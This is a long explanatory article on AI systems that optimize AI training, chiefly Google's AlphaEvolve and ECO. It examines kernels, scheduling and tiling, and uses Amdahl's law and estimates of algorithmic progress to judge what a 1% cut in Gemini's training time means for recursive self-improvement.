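# AI systems that improve AI training: what their optimizations show about recursive self-improvement

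## What does training an AI model involve, and where can software make it cheaper?

AI systems now write some of the software used to train AI systems, and they have begun to help design the chips that run it. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent (a program in which a language model writes and revises code) that runs on Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had sped up one operation inside Gemini by 23%, which cut the training time of Gemini itself by 1%. Results like this have revived an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965, that machines could design better machines, which would design better ones in turn. This is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

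The distance between 23% and 1% makes little sense without some picture of what a training run consists of.

### From the recipe down to the data centre

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed set of calculations that use them. Training sets the parameters. A program feeds the model a batch of text, compares its prediction for each next word with the actual word, calculates which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and makes those small adjustments. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months, in a stage called pre-training. A shorter stage, post-training, prepares the model for conversation, coding or other work.

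Researchers decide most of the details of training beforehand in a training recipe. The recipe specifies the architecture (which calculations the model does, and in which order), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's weights based on its errors), the data and its order, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. Researchers write the recipe in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which lets them state the mathematics and mostly ignore the chip that will run it.

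A compiler translates the recipe's operations into kernels. A kernel is the program that runs one operation on the chip, and a faster kernel means that the same model takes less chip time (Qu, Wang and colleagues, *CompoundingKernel*, 2026). Compilers generate many kernels automatically, but specialists write others by hand where speed matters most. *KernelEvolve* (2026), from Meta, puts this work at two to eight weeks of expert effort for each kernel on each kind of chip. Triton, a popular language for kernels, compiles to chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Meta, but a kernel that is fast on one can be slow on another because their memories differ in size and layout.

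The chips are accelerators, mainly NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks. An NVIDIA H100 can perform just under a quadrillion operations a second, according to its specification sheet.

A large training run uses thousands of accelerator chips at once, in data centres shared with many other jobs. Software called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips. Scheduling a training run is difficult because its chips work in lockstep, so the run cannot start until the scheduler has found all the chips it needs, with the right connections between them. The program saves its progress at intervals during the run, and after a failure it loses any work done since the last save.

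Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, a 2026 paper on Google's TPUs, give a way to see how much each layer wastes. They multiply three fractions:

- the share of time in which a job has all its chips available;
- the share of that time in which the job makes progress that survives in a saved checkpoint;
- the speed of the program as a share of what the chip could do in theory.

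None of the three can exceed 100%, so we can calculate how much each could still improve. Google's scheduler already scores above 95% on the first for jobs of every size, so a perfect scheduler could add at most about 5%. The program itself usually has more room to improve. One technique that overlaps calculation with communication between chips raised throughput by up to 1.38 times, and a language model with 500 billion parameters then reached 72% of theoretical peak on 1,024 chips. That is a good score, but it still leaves room for a further speed-up of almost 1.4 times. However, Wongpanich and colleagues say that a single optimization rarely makes a significant difference to program efficiency across the whole fleet, because there are too many kernels and kinds of job.

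### Why a kernel's speed depends on moving data

A kernel's running time often depends on how long it takes to move data, as well as on how much arithmetic it does. An accelerator keeps most of its data in a large memory beside the processor, and has a much smaller and faster memory on the chip. Numbers have to be moved from the large memory to the small one before the chip can multiply them.

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives a rule of thumb for how long a kernel takes. The time for arithmetic is the number of operations divided by the chip's operations per second, and the time for moving data is the number of bytes divided by the memory's bytes per second. A chip can usually do both at once, so the kernel takes about as long as the slower of the two. Google's TPU v5e performs 197 trillion operations a second and reads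 820 billion bytes a second, so a kernel has to perform about 240 operations for every byte it fetches to keep the arithmetic units busy. For an H100, the number is closer to 300.

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in a neural network, and its speed depends heavily on how the kernel moves data. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, which is 0.7 milliseconds of arithmetic on a v5e. Each entry of the product needs a whole row of one matrix and a whole column of the other. If the kernel fetched both from memory again for each entry, it would perform half an operation per byte. The traffic would take about 335 milliseconds, and the chip would spend more than 99% of that time waiting for data.

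Tiling is the standard remedy. The kernel divides the product into blocks, or tiles, that fit the small memory, and it uses each number it fetches for every entry in the block before it lets the number go. By the textbook's formula, a block of m by n entries allows

m × n / (m + n)

operations per byte, with numbers of two bytes each. Blocks of 128 by 128 give 64 operations per byte. In the example, traffic then takes 2.6 milliseconds, still nearly four times as long as the arithmetic. With blocks of 512 by 512 the figure is 256, traffic falls to 0.65 milliseconds, and the arithmetic becomes the limit at last. (These timings leave out the writing of the result.) The two versions do the same multiplications on the same chip, and one takes almost four times as long as the other.

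Block size is limited because larger blocks fill up the small memory, and neighbouring operations may need part of it. Matrices that don't divide evenly into blocks also leave some blocks partly empty. On a GPU, programmers have to choose block sizes at several levels. *PEAK* (2025), which presents an AI assistant for tuning kernels, describes how they cut the matrices into tiles for the memory that a group of threads shares, then cut those into smaller tiles for the registers, the tiny stores next to the arithmetic units. The best combination of sizes depends on the chip and the matrices, and nobody has a formula that gets it right everywhere. But tiling is well suited to automatic search, because every combination produces the same answer apart from rounding and can be ranked by how fast it runs.

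### Where a saving can land, and how soon it counts

An optimization can change the training recipe, a kernel, the compiler, the scheduler or the chip design. The delay before it helps train the next model varies greatly among these.

Kernel improvements are the quickest to put into use because a new kernel computes the same thing as the old one. Engineers can test it and swap it in within days, in principle even at a checkpoint in the middle of a run. Writing the kernel used to be the slow part, but *KernelEvolve* reports that Meta's system has cut that from weeks to hours.

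A compiler change also takes effect at the next compilation. It reaches every job that uses the compiler, which is risky because a change that speeds up one model can slow down another. Google partly avoids this problem by tuning the compiler's choices for each job. Wongpanich and colleagues report that an automatic system does this continuously for about 70% of the TPU training fleet. A better scheduling rule also helps as soon as it is released. It frees machines that would otherwise sit unused, though it doesn't make any individual run more efficient.

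Improvements to the training recipe take effect more slowly. A new architecture generally requires starting again from random parameters, so the gain has to wait for the next training run. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that improvements to post-training take much less time.

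A better chip takes years to design, manufacture and install. Davidson and colleagues estimate only the manufacturing time. They suggest that a factory can start making a new design within weeks but would need about twelve months to produce as many chips as already exist. They base this estimate on NVIDIA's revenue growth and call it rough. If the improvement requires a new factory, building it alone takes years. Google's announcements give some sense of the pace. In May 2025 the company said that a circuit change from AlphaEvolve had gone into an upcoming TPU. A year later, in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), its chief scientist Jeff Dean was still describing an AlphaEvolve circuit as part of "next-generation" TPUs.

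Wongpanich and colleagues found that programs tend to use a new accelerator inefficiently at first and come closer to its theoretical speed as engineers adapt the compiler and the models to it. Each generation of hardware therefore creates new, easy savings from tuning kernels, but it also wipes out many of the old ones. *KernelEvolve* gives the cycle as 12 to 18 months, after which much of the tuning has to start over. Improvements to the training recipe don't have to be redone for each new chip.

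The hardware also limits how much faster kernels can get. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example: if kernels run at 50% of what the hardware allows, improving them can at most double their speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. The possible gain from better kernels depends on the starting point. Qu and colleagues report that on NVIDIA's recent B200 chip, a perfect kernel would run about ten times as fast as the baseline on two of a benchmark's sets of problems, and 38 times as fast on a set of low-precision problems. The standard libraries are not yet well optimized for those operations on this chip. A tenfold gain is unlikely on operations that Google or NVIDIA have been optimizing for years.

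### Training is not inference

Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a question or rank an advertisement. Many of the speed-ups that companies announce apply only to inference, but readers can easily mistake them for improvements to training.

Training and serving a model put different loads on the chip. Training pushes large batches of text through the model, and the goal is total throughput. When a company serves a model to users, latency (how long each user waits) also matters and the demands on memory change, as Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* notes. By the rule of thumb from the tiling example, when the batch is small compared with the model's own matrices, the operations per byte roughly equal the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the batch. A training run easily exceeds 240 tokens per copy of the model. A server that produces one token at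 a time for a few dozen users falls well short, so memory traffic limits its speed. A kernel that greatly speeds up serving may therefore do nothing for a training run.

Meta's system, for example, covers both training and inference, but the models it optimizes recommend content and rank advertisements. Much of the argument for it in *KernelEvolve* concerns serving those models, which perform hundreds of trillions of ad-ranking inferences a day. Serving them more efficiently is worth a great deal of money to Meta, but it doesn't directly speed up the development of the next language model.

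Cheaper inference could indirectly help AI training. It frees chips that a company can use for training. Some post-training methods have the model generate huge numbers of answers and then learn from the good ones, so inference is part of the cost of training. And if AI agents do research, the cost of running them is an inference cost. But a reported inference speed-up doesn't show how strong these effects are.

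### Algorithmic efficiency and the feedback loop

Researchers usually measure progress across the whole field by algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability. This measure does not depend on any single kernel or recipe. If a new recipe reaches the same capability with half the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

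*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that training efficiency roughly triples each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. The computing power that a dollar buys grows more slowly, by a factor of 1.3 a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, which works out to a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

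All of these numbers are uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists published estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measured how much capability rose from year to year among models trained with similar computing power, and got answers between 0.1 and 1.6 units on its scale. The estimates vary partly because the gains depend on size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total gain of only 7.9 times in very small models, while an earlier estimate for the field as a whole implied 22,000 times over a decade. It also found that two changes produced most of the gain at the scale of 2023's models. Replacing the older LSTM architecture with the Transformer accounted for 72% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale), and a better balance between model size and the amount of data accounted for most of the rest.

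Most of these estimates count operations. A faster kernel performs the same operations in less time, so AlphaEvolve's 23% kernel speedup would not show up in them. But the GPT-2 figure measures training time, which a faster kernel does shorten. Cunningham and colleagues also count kernels as a component of overall efficiency, which is reasonable if computing power means chip-hours rather than operations. Chip-hours are the better unit for comparing a 1% cut in training time with a yearly factor of three, because we can then measure both on the same scale.

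Cunningham and colleagues say a feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Almost every technology has one by that definition. Engineers have long used computers to design computers, and AI has had its own loops for years. In the loop discussed here, a model finds a saving that makes the next model cheaper or better, and that model is then used to find more savings. Any of these steps can be weak. The saving may be tiny, a cheaper run may yield a model that is hardly more capable, and the easy savings may be gone by the time a more capable model is available. A loop with one weak step still exists, but it has very little effect. The important question is whether these gains make the next gains come faster.

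## What did AlphaEvolve change at Google, and how?

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its engineers had used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, a kernel for training Gemini, an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, and some compiled code for running a model on GPUs. The same search procedure produced all four improvements, but only the kernel improvement directly shortens Gemini's training.

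### One cycle of the search

An engineer starts a search by giving AlphaEvolve a working program and an evaluator, an automatic test that scores every new version. According to Google DeepMind's white paper on the system, the initial program can be as crude as functions that always return the same constant. AlphaEvolve rewrites only the parts of the code that the engineer marks. The engineer can also supply background material, such as equations or research papers.

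A cycle then goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent program from its database, plus a few other good programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt out of these programs, their scores, and instructions for proposing a change.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit consists of a passage from the parent program and the new code that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edits, which gives a child program, and the evaluator runs and scores the child.
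5. If the child looks promising, the system adds it to the database, where it can become a parent in a later cycle.

Many cycles run at once, so one slow test doesn't hold up the whole search.

The white paper illustrates this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version of the program, whose classifier labelled 79.6% of the images correctly, and the current version, whose classifier reached 86.2%. It also includes a request for a new idea to improve the code. The language model's response is that the network is too simple and should have six processing blocks instead of three, along with a different optimizer. The evaluator can then train the new classifier and measure its accuracy.

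The model's explanation doesn't have to be correct for this to work. If the larger network performs worse, it gets a low score and the search continues from other programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which covers AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator testing their fitness. The comparison slightly understates the language model's contribution. Mutations in nature are random, while the model was trained on a great deal of code and is given the scores of earlier attempts, so its guesses are much better than random.

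AlphaEvolve also needs a way to avoid getting stuck on one design. If its database kept only the highest-scoring programs, it would soon fill up with near copies of one program. Every small change to that program might make it slower, while a completely different design that started out slower could have overtaken it with a few more edits. The database's design is based partly on two standard remedies for this problem.

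MAP-Elites sorts programs by their features and keeps the best one of each type. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied AlphaEvolve to a method for computing on encrypted data, mentions program length and code complexity as such features. When programs are sorted by length, the best short program is kept even if a longer one is faster. The island model splits the programs into populations, called islands, that evolve independently, so an early success on one island can't displace the programs on the others. Occasionally the system restarts an island with good programs from other islands.

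Testing candidate programs often takes the most computing. AlphaEvolve can run tests in order of difficulty and drop a program that crashes or does badly on a small case before running the more demanding ones. A search needs only thousands of samples from the language models, so it can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing a single candidate. FunSearch, Google's earlier system from 2023, needed millions of samples, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. That ruled out most questions about AI training, since timing a kernel requires real accelerators and training even a small model can take hours.

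Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the manual for the version that Google now sells, recommends scores that vary continuously. A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Running time is close to ideal in this respect, because a precise enough measurement can detect even a 0.1% improvement. The evaluator can also return several scores, and a language model can grade properties that are hard to write a test for, such as the simplicity of the code.

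The version of AlphaEvolve that Google DeepMind described in 2025 used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated candidates quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed a better idea. The system could also evolve its prompts. A language model suggested new instructions, which the system kept in a separate database and improved alongside the programs. Google has since replaced the models several times. According to Google Cloud, the commercial version used Gemini 2.5 Flash by default until the end of June 2026 and has used Gemini 4 Argon by default since 26 October 2026. Replacing the model takes little more than changing a setting, because the search procedure doesn't depend on which model it uses.

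People still choose the problem and write the evaluator. Alexander Novikov, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, told VentureBeat that the team tries to find critical pieces where a speed-up would have as much impact as possible (*Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*). The results from Google are therefore not a random sample of what AlphaEvolve can do.

### A rule for choosing tile sizes

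One of these pieces was a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. Its speed depends on how it divides matrices into tiles, and the best tile size is different for each of the many matrix shapes it has to handle.

Engineers had two ways to pick the block sizes. They could have a program try many sizes for each matrix shape and keep the fastest, but they had to repeat this tuning every time a researcher changed a shape, which interrupted the research. Or they could write a heuristic, a general rule that takes the shapes of the matrices and returns a block size immediately. Experts had designed a heuristic for Google's kernel. A good one is hard to write because it has to account for the chip, its memory, the quirks of the compiler, and any extra operations the kernel does along the way.

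AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the kernel's block sizes, rather than the best block size for any particular shape, and left the kernel itself unchanged. Each candidate rule was a piece of code, and the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs with the block sizes that code chose.

Block sizes don't change what the kernel calculates, so a bad rule can't make its output wrong. Google DeepMind calls this correctness "by construction". A bad rule can only make the kernel slow or produce blocks that don't fit in memory, and either problem shows up as soon as the evaluator runs it.

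A rule might work well only on the shapes used in the search. In the extreme case, it could be a list of good block sizes for those shapes and be useless for all others. To guard against this, Google DeepMind automatically collected realistic shapes from the kernel's users. The search used half of them, and the engineers then used the other half to test whether the rule worked in general.

The resulting rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and this reduced Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The overall saving is much smaller because training includes much other work besides this kernel. Google put the rule into production.

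The white paper is a little vague about what the 23% covers. It describes one important kernel but gives the figure as an average "across all kernels", which probably means versions of that kernel for different shapes. It also doesn't say whether the average includes the shapes used in the search or only those used in the test, which would matter if the gain on the test shapes was clearly lower. The 1% depends much less on how the engineers chose their shapes, because it is a figure for Gemini's training as a whole.

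Google DeepMind also claims in the paper's abstract that AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the language model it runs on. A model has to finish training before it can propose edits, so the speedup can only benefit a later Gemini model than the one that proposed the edits. Google DeepMind doesn't specify which version of Gemini trained faster.

The rule also saved engineering time, but Google DeepMind has given two accounts of how much. According to the white paper, work on the kernel fell from several months of dedicated engineering to days of automated experiments. According to the company's blog post from the same week, it fell from weeks to days. Going from four months to four days, for example, would be a thirtyfold saving, while going from three weeks to four days would be about a fivefold one.

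Neither account mentions how long it took to write the evaluator and set up the search. According to the blog post, most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems took only hours to set up. But in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, subject experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The tiling problem was probably among the easier ones to set up, because the engineers already knew they wanted a shorter running time, the kernel's users supplied the test cases, and no candidate could give a wrong answer.

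A good rule also lets researchers change the shape of a matrix without tuning the kernel again. The 1% doesn't include the time this saves them, and nobody outside Google knows how much that is.

### A scoring rule for the data-centre scheduler

The scheduling result is older than the kernel result. Borg, Google's data-centre scheduler, assigns jobs to machines, and every job needs CPU and memory. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept another job, even if many of its processor cores are free. Google DeepMind calls this leftover capacity "stranded".

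Borg gives each suitable machine a score and sends the job to the machine with the highest one, although other considerations also come in. AlphaEvolve started from the scoring function that Google was already using and evolved a new one, which fits on a few lines. Let c be the share of a machine's free CPU that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The new function is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

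Suppose that a job needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory, and four machines have room for it:

| Machine | Free now | c | m | Score | Left over afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| B | 16 cores, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 | 12 cores, 4 GB |
| C | 5 cores, 20 GB | 0.8 | 0.8 | −3.60 | 1 core, 4 GB |
| D | 40 cores, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.2 | −2.80 | 36 cores, 64 GB |

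Machine A easily beats machine B. On A, the job takes half of the free CPU and half of the free memory, leaving room for a second job of the same kind. On B, it would leave 12 cores with only 4 GB of memory between them, stranding most of those cores. The difference in score comes from the terms m/c and c/m, which add up to 2 when c and m are equal, as on A, and to more when they differ. For B they add up to about 3.5.

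The terms c and m themselves favour machines with more free space, so A also beats C, even though the job fits both equally evenly. Best fit, a classic packing method, fills the tightest space first and would have chosen C. Machine D has so much room that it beats all the others, although the job fits it slightly unevenly. The function therefore trades off balance against free space. The search found a trade-off that suits Google's mix of jobs and machines, and another company's data centres might need a different one.

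As with tiling, the engineers chose the problem so that a bad candidate could do little harm. Borg first finds the machines that can run the job, and the function only ranks those. A poor function would waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

The evaluator was a simulator, because trying out thousands of scoring functions on live data centres would have been too risky. It replayed historical snapshots of Google's workloads and calculated how well each function would have packed them. Google DeepMind then tested the best function on recent workloads not used in the search. It beat the existing function there too, and Google rolled it out to all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results. On average, the new function recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, capacity that would otherwise be stranded.

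This result has the best evidence of the four. A simulator can easily be wrong about a real data centre, but here the engineers could check its prediction against measurements from real ones. According to the blog post, the function had been running for over a year by May 2025, so the gain wasn't a brief effect of the switch. However, all the measurements are Google's own, and Google DeepMind gives neither a margin of error nor the raw data.

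An early version of AlphaEvolve found the function before May 2024, and Google did not release its Gemini 2.0 models until the end of that year. The search therefore didn't need the Gemini 2.0 models that the white paper describes, or newer ones.

Google DeepMind could have used deep reinforcement learning instead, training a neural network by trial and error to score the machines. It chose AlphaEvolve partly because the function AlphaEvolve wrote performed better and partly because engineers can read that function. When a job ends up on an unexpected machine, they can put the numbers into the formula and see why. A neural network's decision would be much harder to debug, which is a serious drawback in a system that everything else at Google depends on.

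The 0.7% can't be added to the kernel's 1%, which is a reduction in Gemini's training time on TPUs. The scheduling function deals only with CPU and memory, so most of what it recovers is probably ordinary server capacity. Some of that capacity may help with AI work, such as preparing training data, but it isn't equivalent to 0.7% more accelerators.

### Faster attention, and a famous result that isn't in use

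AlphaEvolve's largest percentage gain at Google came from attention, the operation a Transformer uses to relate each word of a text to the others. FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for attention. A compiler called XLA translates Google's version into machine code through several intermediate versions, each more detailed than the last. AlphaEvolve edited these intermediate versions directly. Engineers normally look at them only for debugging, and the compiler has already optimized them heavily.

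The white paper reports a speed-up of 32% for the FlashAttention kernel and 15% for the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The blog post reports a kernel speed-up of "up to" 32.5%. The two kernel figures probably come from the same measurement, but "up to" normally refers to the best of several cases, and the white paper describes only one configuration.

An edit to compiled code can easily change what the code calculates, so here the engineers could not rely on correctness by construction. Instead, the system compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. This procedure takes more work than the one for tiling, and it uses some of the expert time that the search is supposed to save.

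AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention speedup was for a Transformer that Google runs on GPUs for inference, so it did not shorten Gemini's training. This is easy to miss because the blog post describes the speedup right after the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, in a section on AI training and inference. Google DeepMind doesn't claim to have put the faster code into production. It says such optimizations could potentially be built into compilers.

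The fourth result, the simplified TPU circuit, can't affect training until Google has built the chip.

Mathematicians paid the most attention to an AlphaEvolve result outside the four, a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found a better one for matrices of this kind. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods, and that program found the new one after 15 successive changes to such things as its optimizer and the way the search starts.

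The Gemini kernel is faster because it divides the work into different blocks. It still multiplies matrices in the same way as before, without the new method. In the white paper, the 48-multiplication method appears among the new algorithms, separately from the work on Google's computing systems, and Google DeepMind reports no use of it in training. It probably wouldn't help much there, because it saves only one multiplication in 49 and, as the earlier example of tiling showed, a kernel can spend far more time waiting for data than multiplying.

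### ECO and the rest of Google's code

AlphaEvolve is useful when engineers already know which piece of code they want to speed up. But a large share of the processor time in Google's data centres goes to programs that are individually too small to be worth an engineer's effort. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Google built for this problem. The system looks for known mistakes throughout Google's code and has a language model fix them, rather than evolving code as AlphaEvolve does.

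The system first searched decades of changes to Google's code for those that had made a program faster. From these it built a database of inefficient coding habits and their remedies. One habit is adding items to a list one at a time without reserving space for them. Whenever the list outgrows its space, the program may have to copy everything to a larger one, so the remedy is to reserve enough space at the start. Another habit, by far the largest category in the database, is keeping data sorted when nothing needs it sorted.

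ECO then searches the functions that use the most processor time, which it identifies from Google's constant sampling of what all its machines are doing. It looks for code that resembles a known mistake because exact matches are rare. Two programmers who make the same mistake will use different variable names and arrange the code differently.

A language model then writes the fix. In the paper's experiments, this was Gemini Pro 1.0, which Google had trained further on about 55,000 earlier improvements and other code. Fixes like these are difficult for a compiler, which may only make changes it can prove are safe. In one case, the model had to infer that a file reader could provide the number of records in the file, and that nearly all of them would end up in the list. In another, it had to infer that the list would never hold more than three items.

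Every fix has to pass automatic tests, a check by the language model itself, and a review by a human engineer, which Google requires for all code changes. ECO keeps monitoring the code after release. A small team decides which mistakes ECO should look for next.

By the time of the paper, ECO had made over 6,400 changes that affected more than 25,000 lines of code, or about four lines per change. Engineers had to undo fewer than 0.5% of the changes, or around 30. Lin and colleagues put the saving at the equivalent of several hundred thousand CPU cores.

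This is a lot of hardware, but it consists of CPUs, and ECO optimizes C++ programs that run on ordinary servers. The paper doesn't claim that ECO shortens model training. ECO mostly spreads improvements that Google's engineers had already invented. That can be very valuable in a company with billions of lines of code, but it is different from discovering a scoring function that nobody had thought of. According to Lin and colleagues, most of the difficulty was in finding the right places to change and catching errors. For the rest, a language model that is fairly weak by today's standards was good enough, though Google has kept updating the model.

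### What Google has reported since

A year after the first announcement, Google DeepMind published a longer list of results. AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. It had also found better rules for choosing which data to discard when a cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data) is full. This took two days, where the same job had previously taken people months.

Two other results concern Google's software. Spanner, one of Google's main databases, regularly merges and rewrites its files in the background, so it writes more data to storage than its users asked it to. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for deciding when and what to merge, which cut the ratio of data written to data users asked to write by 20%. It also gave engineers ideas for new compiler strategies that reduce the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. Neither result obviously makes training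 runs shorter, although Google DeepMind lists both under AI infrastructure.

The post reports that one customer, the Swedish payments company Klarna, doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models and also improved the model's quality. According to Klarna's engineers, cited in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), the search took three weeks and went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs, or about one every five minutes. Schrödinger, which makes drug discovery software, reported roughly fourfold speed-ups in both training and running models that predict the forces between atoms.

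Klarna's doubling of training speed is hard to compare with Google's 1% cut in training time, because the starting points were probably very different. Specialists at Google had been tuning Gemini's training code for years, since every per cent is worth a great deal of money at that scale. Klarna is a payments company, and its training code may have had much more room for improvement. Klarna's engineers also credit "deep architectural rewrites", so the search could change far more than a rule for block sizes.

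These are also testimonials in posts that advertise a product, and they don't describe the baseline. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that the advertising company WPP had gained 10% in accuracy with AlphaEvolve, but in July, WPP's lead data scientist put the gain at 5–10%, depending on the use. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius also quote a more restrained description from an engineering director at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. He says that AlphaEvolve makes it routine to test optimizations that used to take too long to explore, while engineers remain responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

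Google has not published a comparable update for Gemini. A Google Cloud post from December 2025 repeated the original figures of 23% and 1%. The May 2026 post gave no figure for training time, and neither did Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius when they described Google's internal uses again in July.

People at Google DeepMind have become much more willing to talk about AI that speeds up AI development. In September 2026, Logan Kilpatrick, a member of its technical staff, said on a podcast that such a feedback loop was already becoming visible in the company's work. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, a Romanian article about his remarks, still used the 23% and 1% figures from 2025 as its example. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had contributed to the leap in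 quality in the Gemini 4 models. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he did not give it all the credit or explain how Google uses it.

Google's most recent figure for AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini's training time still appears to be the 1% from May 2025. Google has published newer figures on who writes its code, but AI can write most of a company's code without shortening its training runs. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* cites Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which puts the share of AI-written code at Google DeepMind above 75%. Only 11.9% of code changes in September 2026 involved very little human intervention.

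## How much is a one per cent cut in training time worth?

AlphaEvolve sped up one of Gemini's kernels by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The overall saving depends on how much of the training time the kernel takes up. Google DeepMind doesn't give that share, but we can work it out with Amdahl's law.

### From 23% to 1%

Suppose that a training run takes 1 unit of time and the kernel takes a share f of it. The rest of the run, 1 − f, takes as long as before when the kernel gets faster. If the kernel becomes s times as fast, its own part shrinks from f to f/s, and the whole run now takes

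1 − f + f/s

Subtracting this from 1 gives the time saved:

saving = f × (1 − 1/s)

This is Amdahl's law. A 23% speed-up means that s is 1.23, so the kernel takes about 81% of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. To shorten the whole run by 1%, f has to be 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. Some people write "23% faster" when they mean 23% less time, which would make f 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. Rounding matters more than this ambiguity, because Google's 1% could stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put f between 2.7% and 8%.

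The kernel therefore probably takes up about a twentieth of Gemini's training time. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in a neural network, so most of Gemini's matrix multiplications presumably run through other kernels, or through code that the compiler generates by itself.

The kernel's small share of the run also limits how much more time it can save. Making the original kernel twice as fast would have saved 2.7% of the run, and making it infinitely fast would have saved 5.3%. A second 23% speed-up would save only about 0.8%, because the kernel now takes up less of the run. The same 23% speed-up would have saved 11% in code that took up 60% of the run.

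The formula assumes that the parts of a run happen one after another. In practice, chips often calculate and exchange data at the same time, and a faster kernel saves no time if the chip then has to wait for data from other chips. If some of AlphaEvolve's gain was lost to such waits, the kernel's real share is higher than 5.3%.

### One per cent in days of progress

Training gets cheaper every year anyway, so we can ask how long the field normally takes to achieve a saving of 1%. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Cutting the training time by 1% raises efficiency, measured in chip-hours, by a factor of 1/0.99. The ordinary time for such a gain is

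ln(1/0.99) / ln(3) ≈ 0.0091 years

or about 3.3 days. (The logarithms are there because yearly gains multiply.) It would take about 109 gains of this size to match one year of progress. These conversions are arithmetic on other people's estimates, so they are only as good as the yearly rate that goes into them.

The factor of three comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues list it beside several others. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated 3.5 for all of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives estimates of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for the largest. The highest figure on the list is Ho's newer best guess of ten a year, which includes post-training. It comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), his survey of published estimates for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research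 institute that tracks trends in AI.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | A 1% saving equals | 1% savings in a year of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training, small models | 9.0 days | 40 |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training, largest models | 4.0 days | 91 |
| 3 times | Pre-training | 3.3 days | 109 |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 2.9 days | 125 |
| 10 times | All of training | 1.6 days | 229 |

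Raising the rate from three to ten only halves the answer, and a 1% saving is worth less than two weeks under every estimate. Ho gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. A 1% saving would be worth 5.3 days at a rate of 2 and just under one day at a rate of 50.

That is an extremely wide range. One common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the compute needed to train them fell. Usually only a handful of models qualify, so one odd pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

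The other method is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once, which requires assumptions about how progress works. One of Ho's papers assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and could make the result badly wrong. Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of his paper's estimate.

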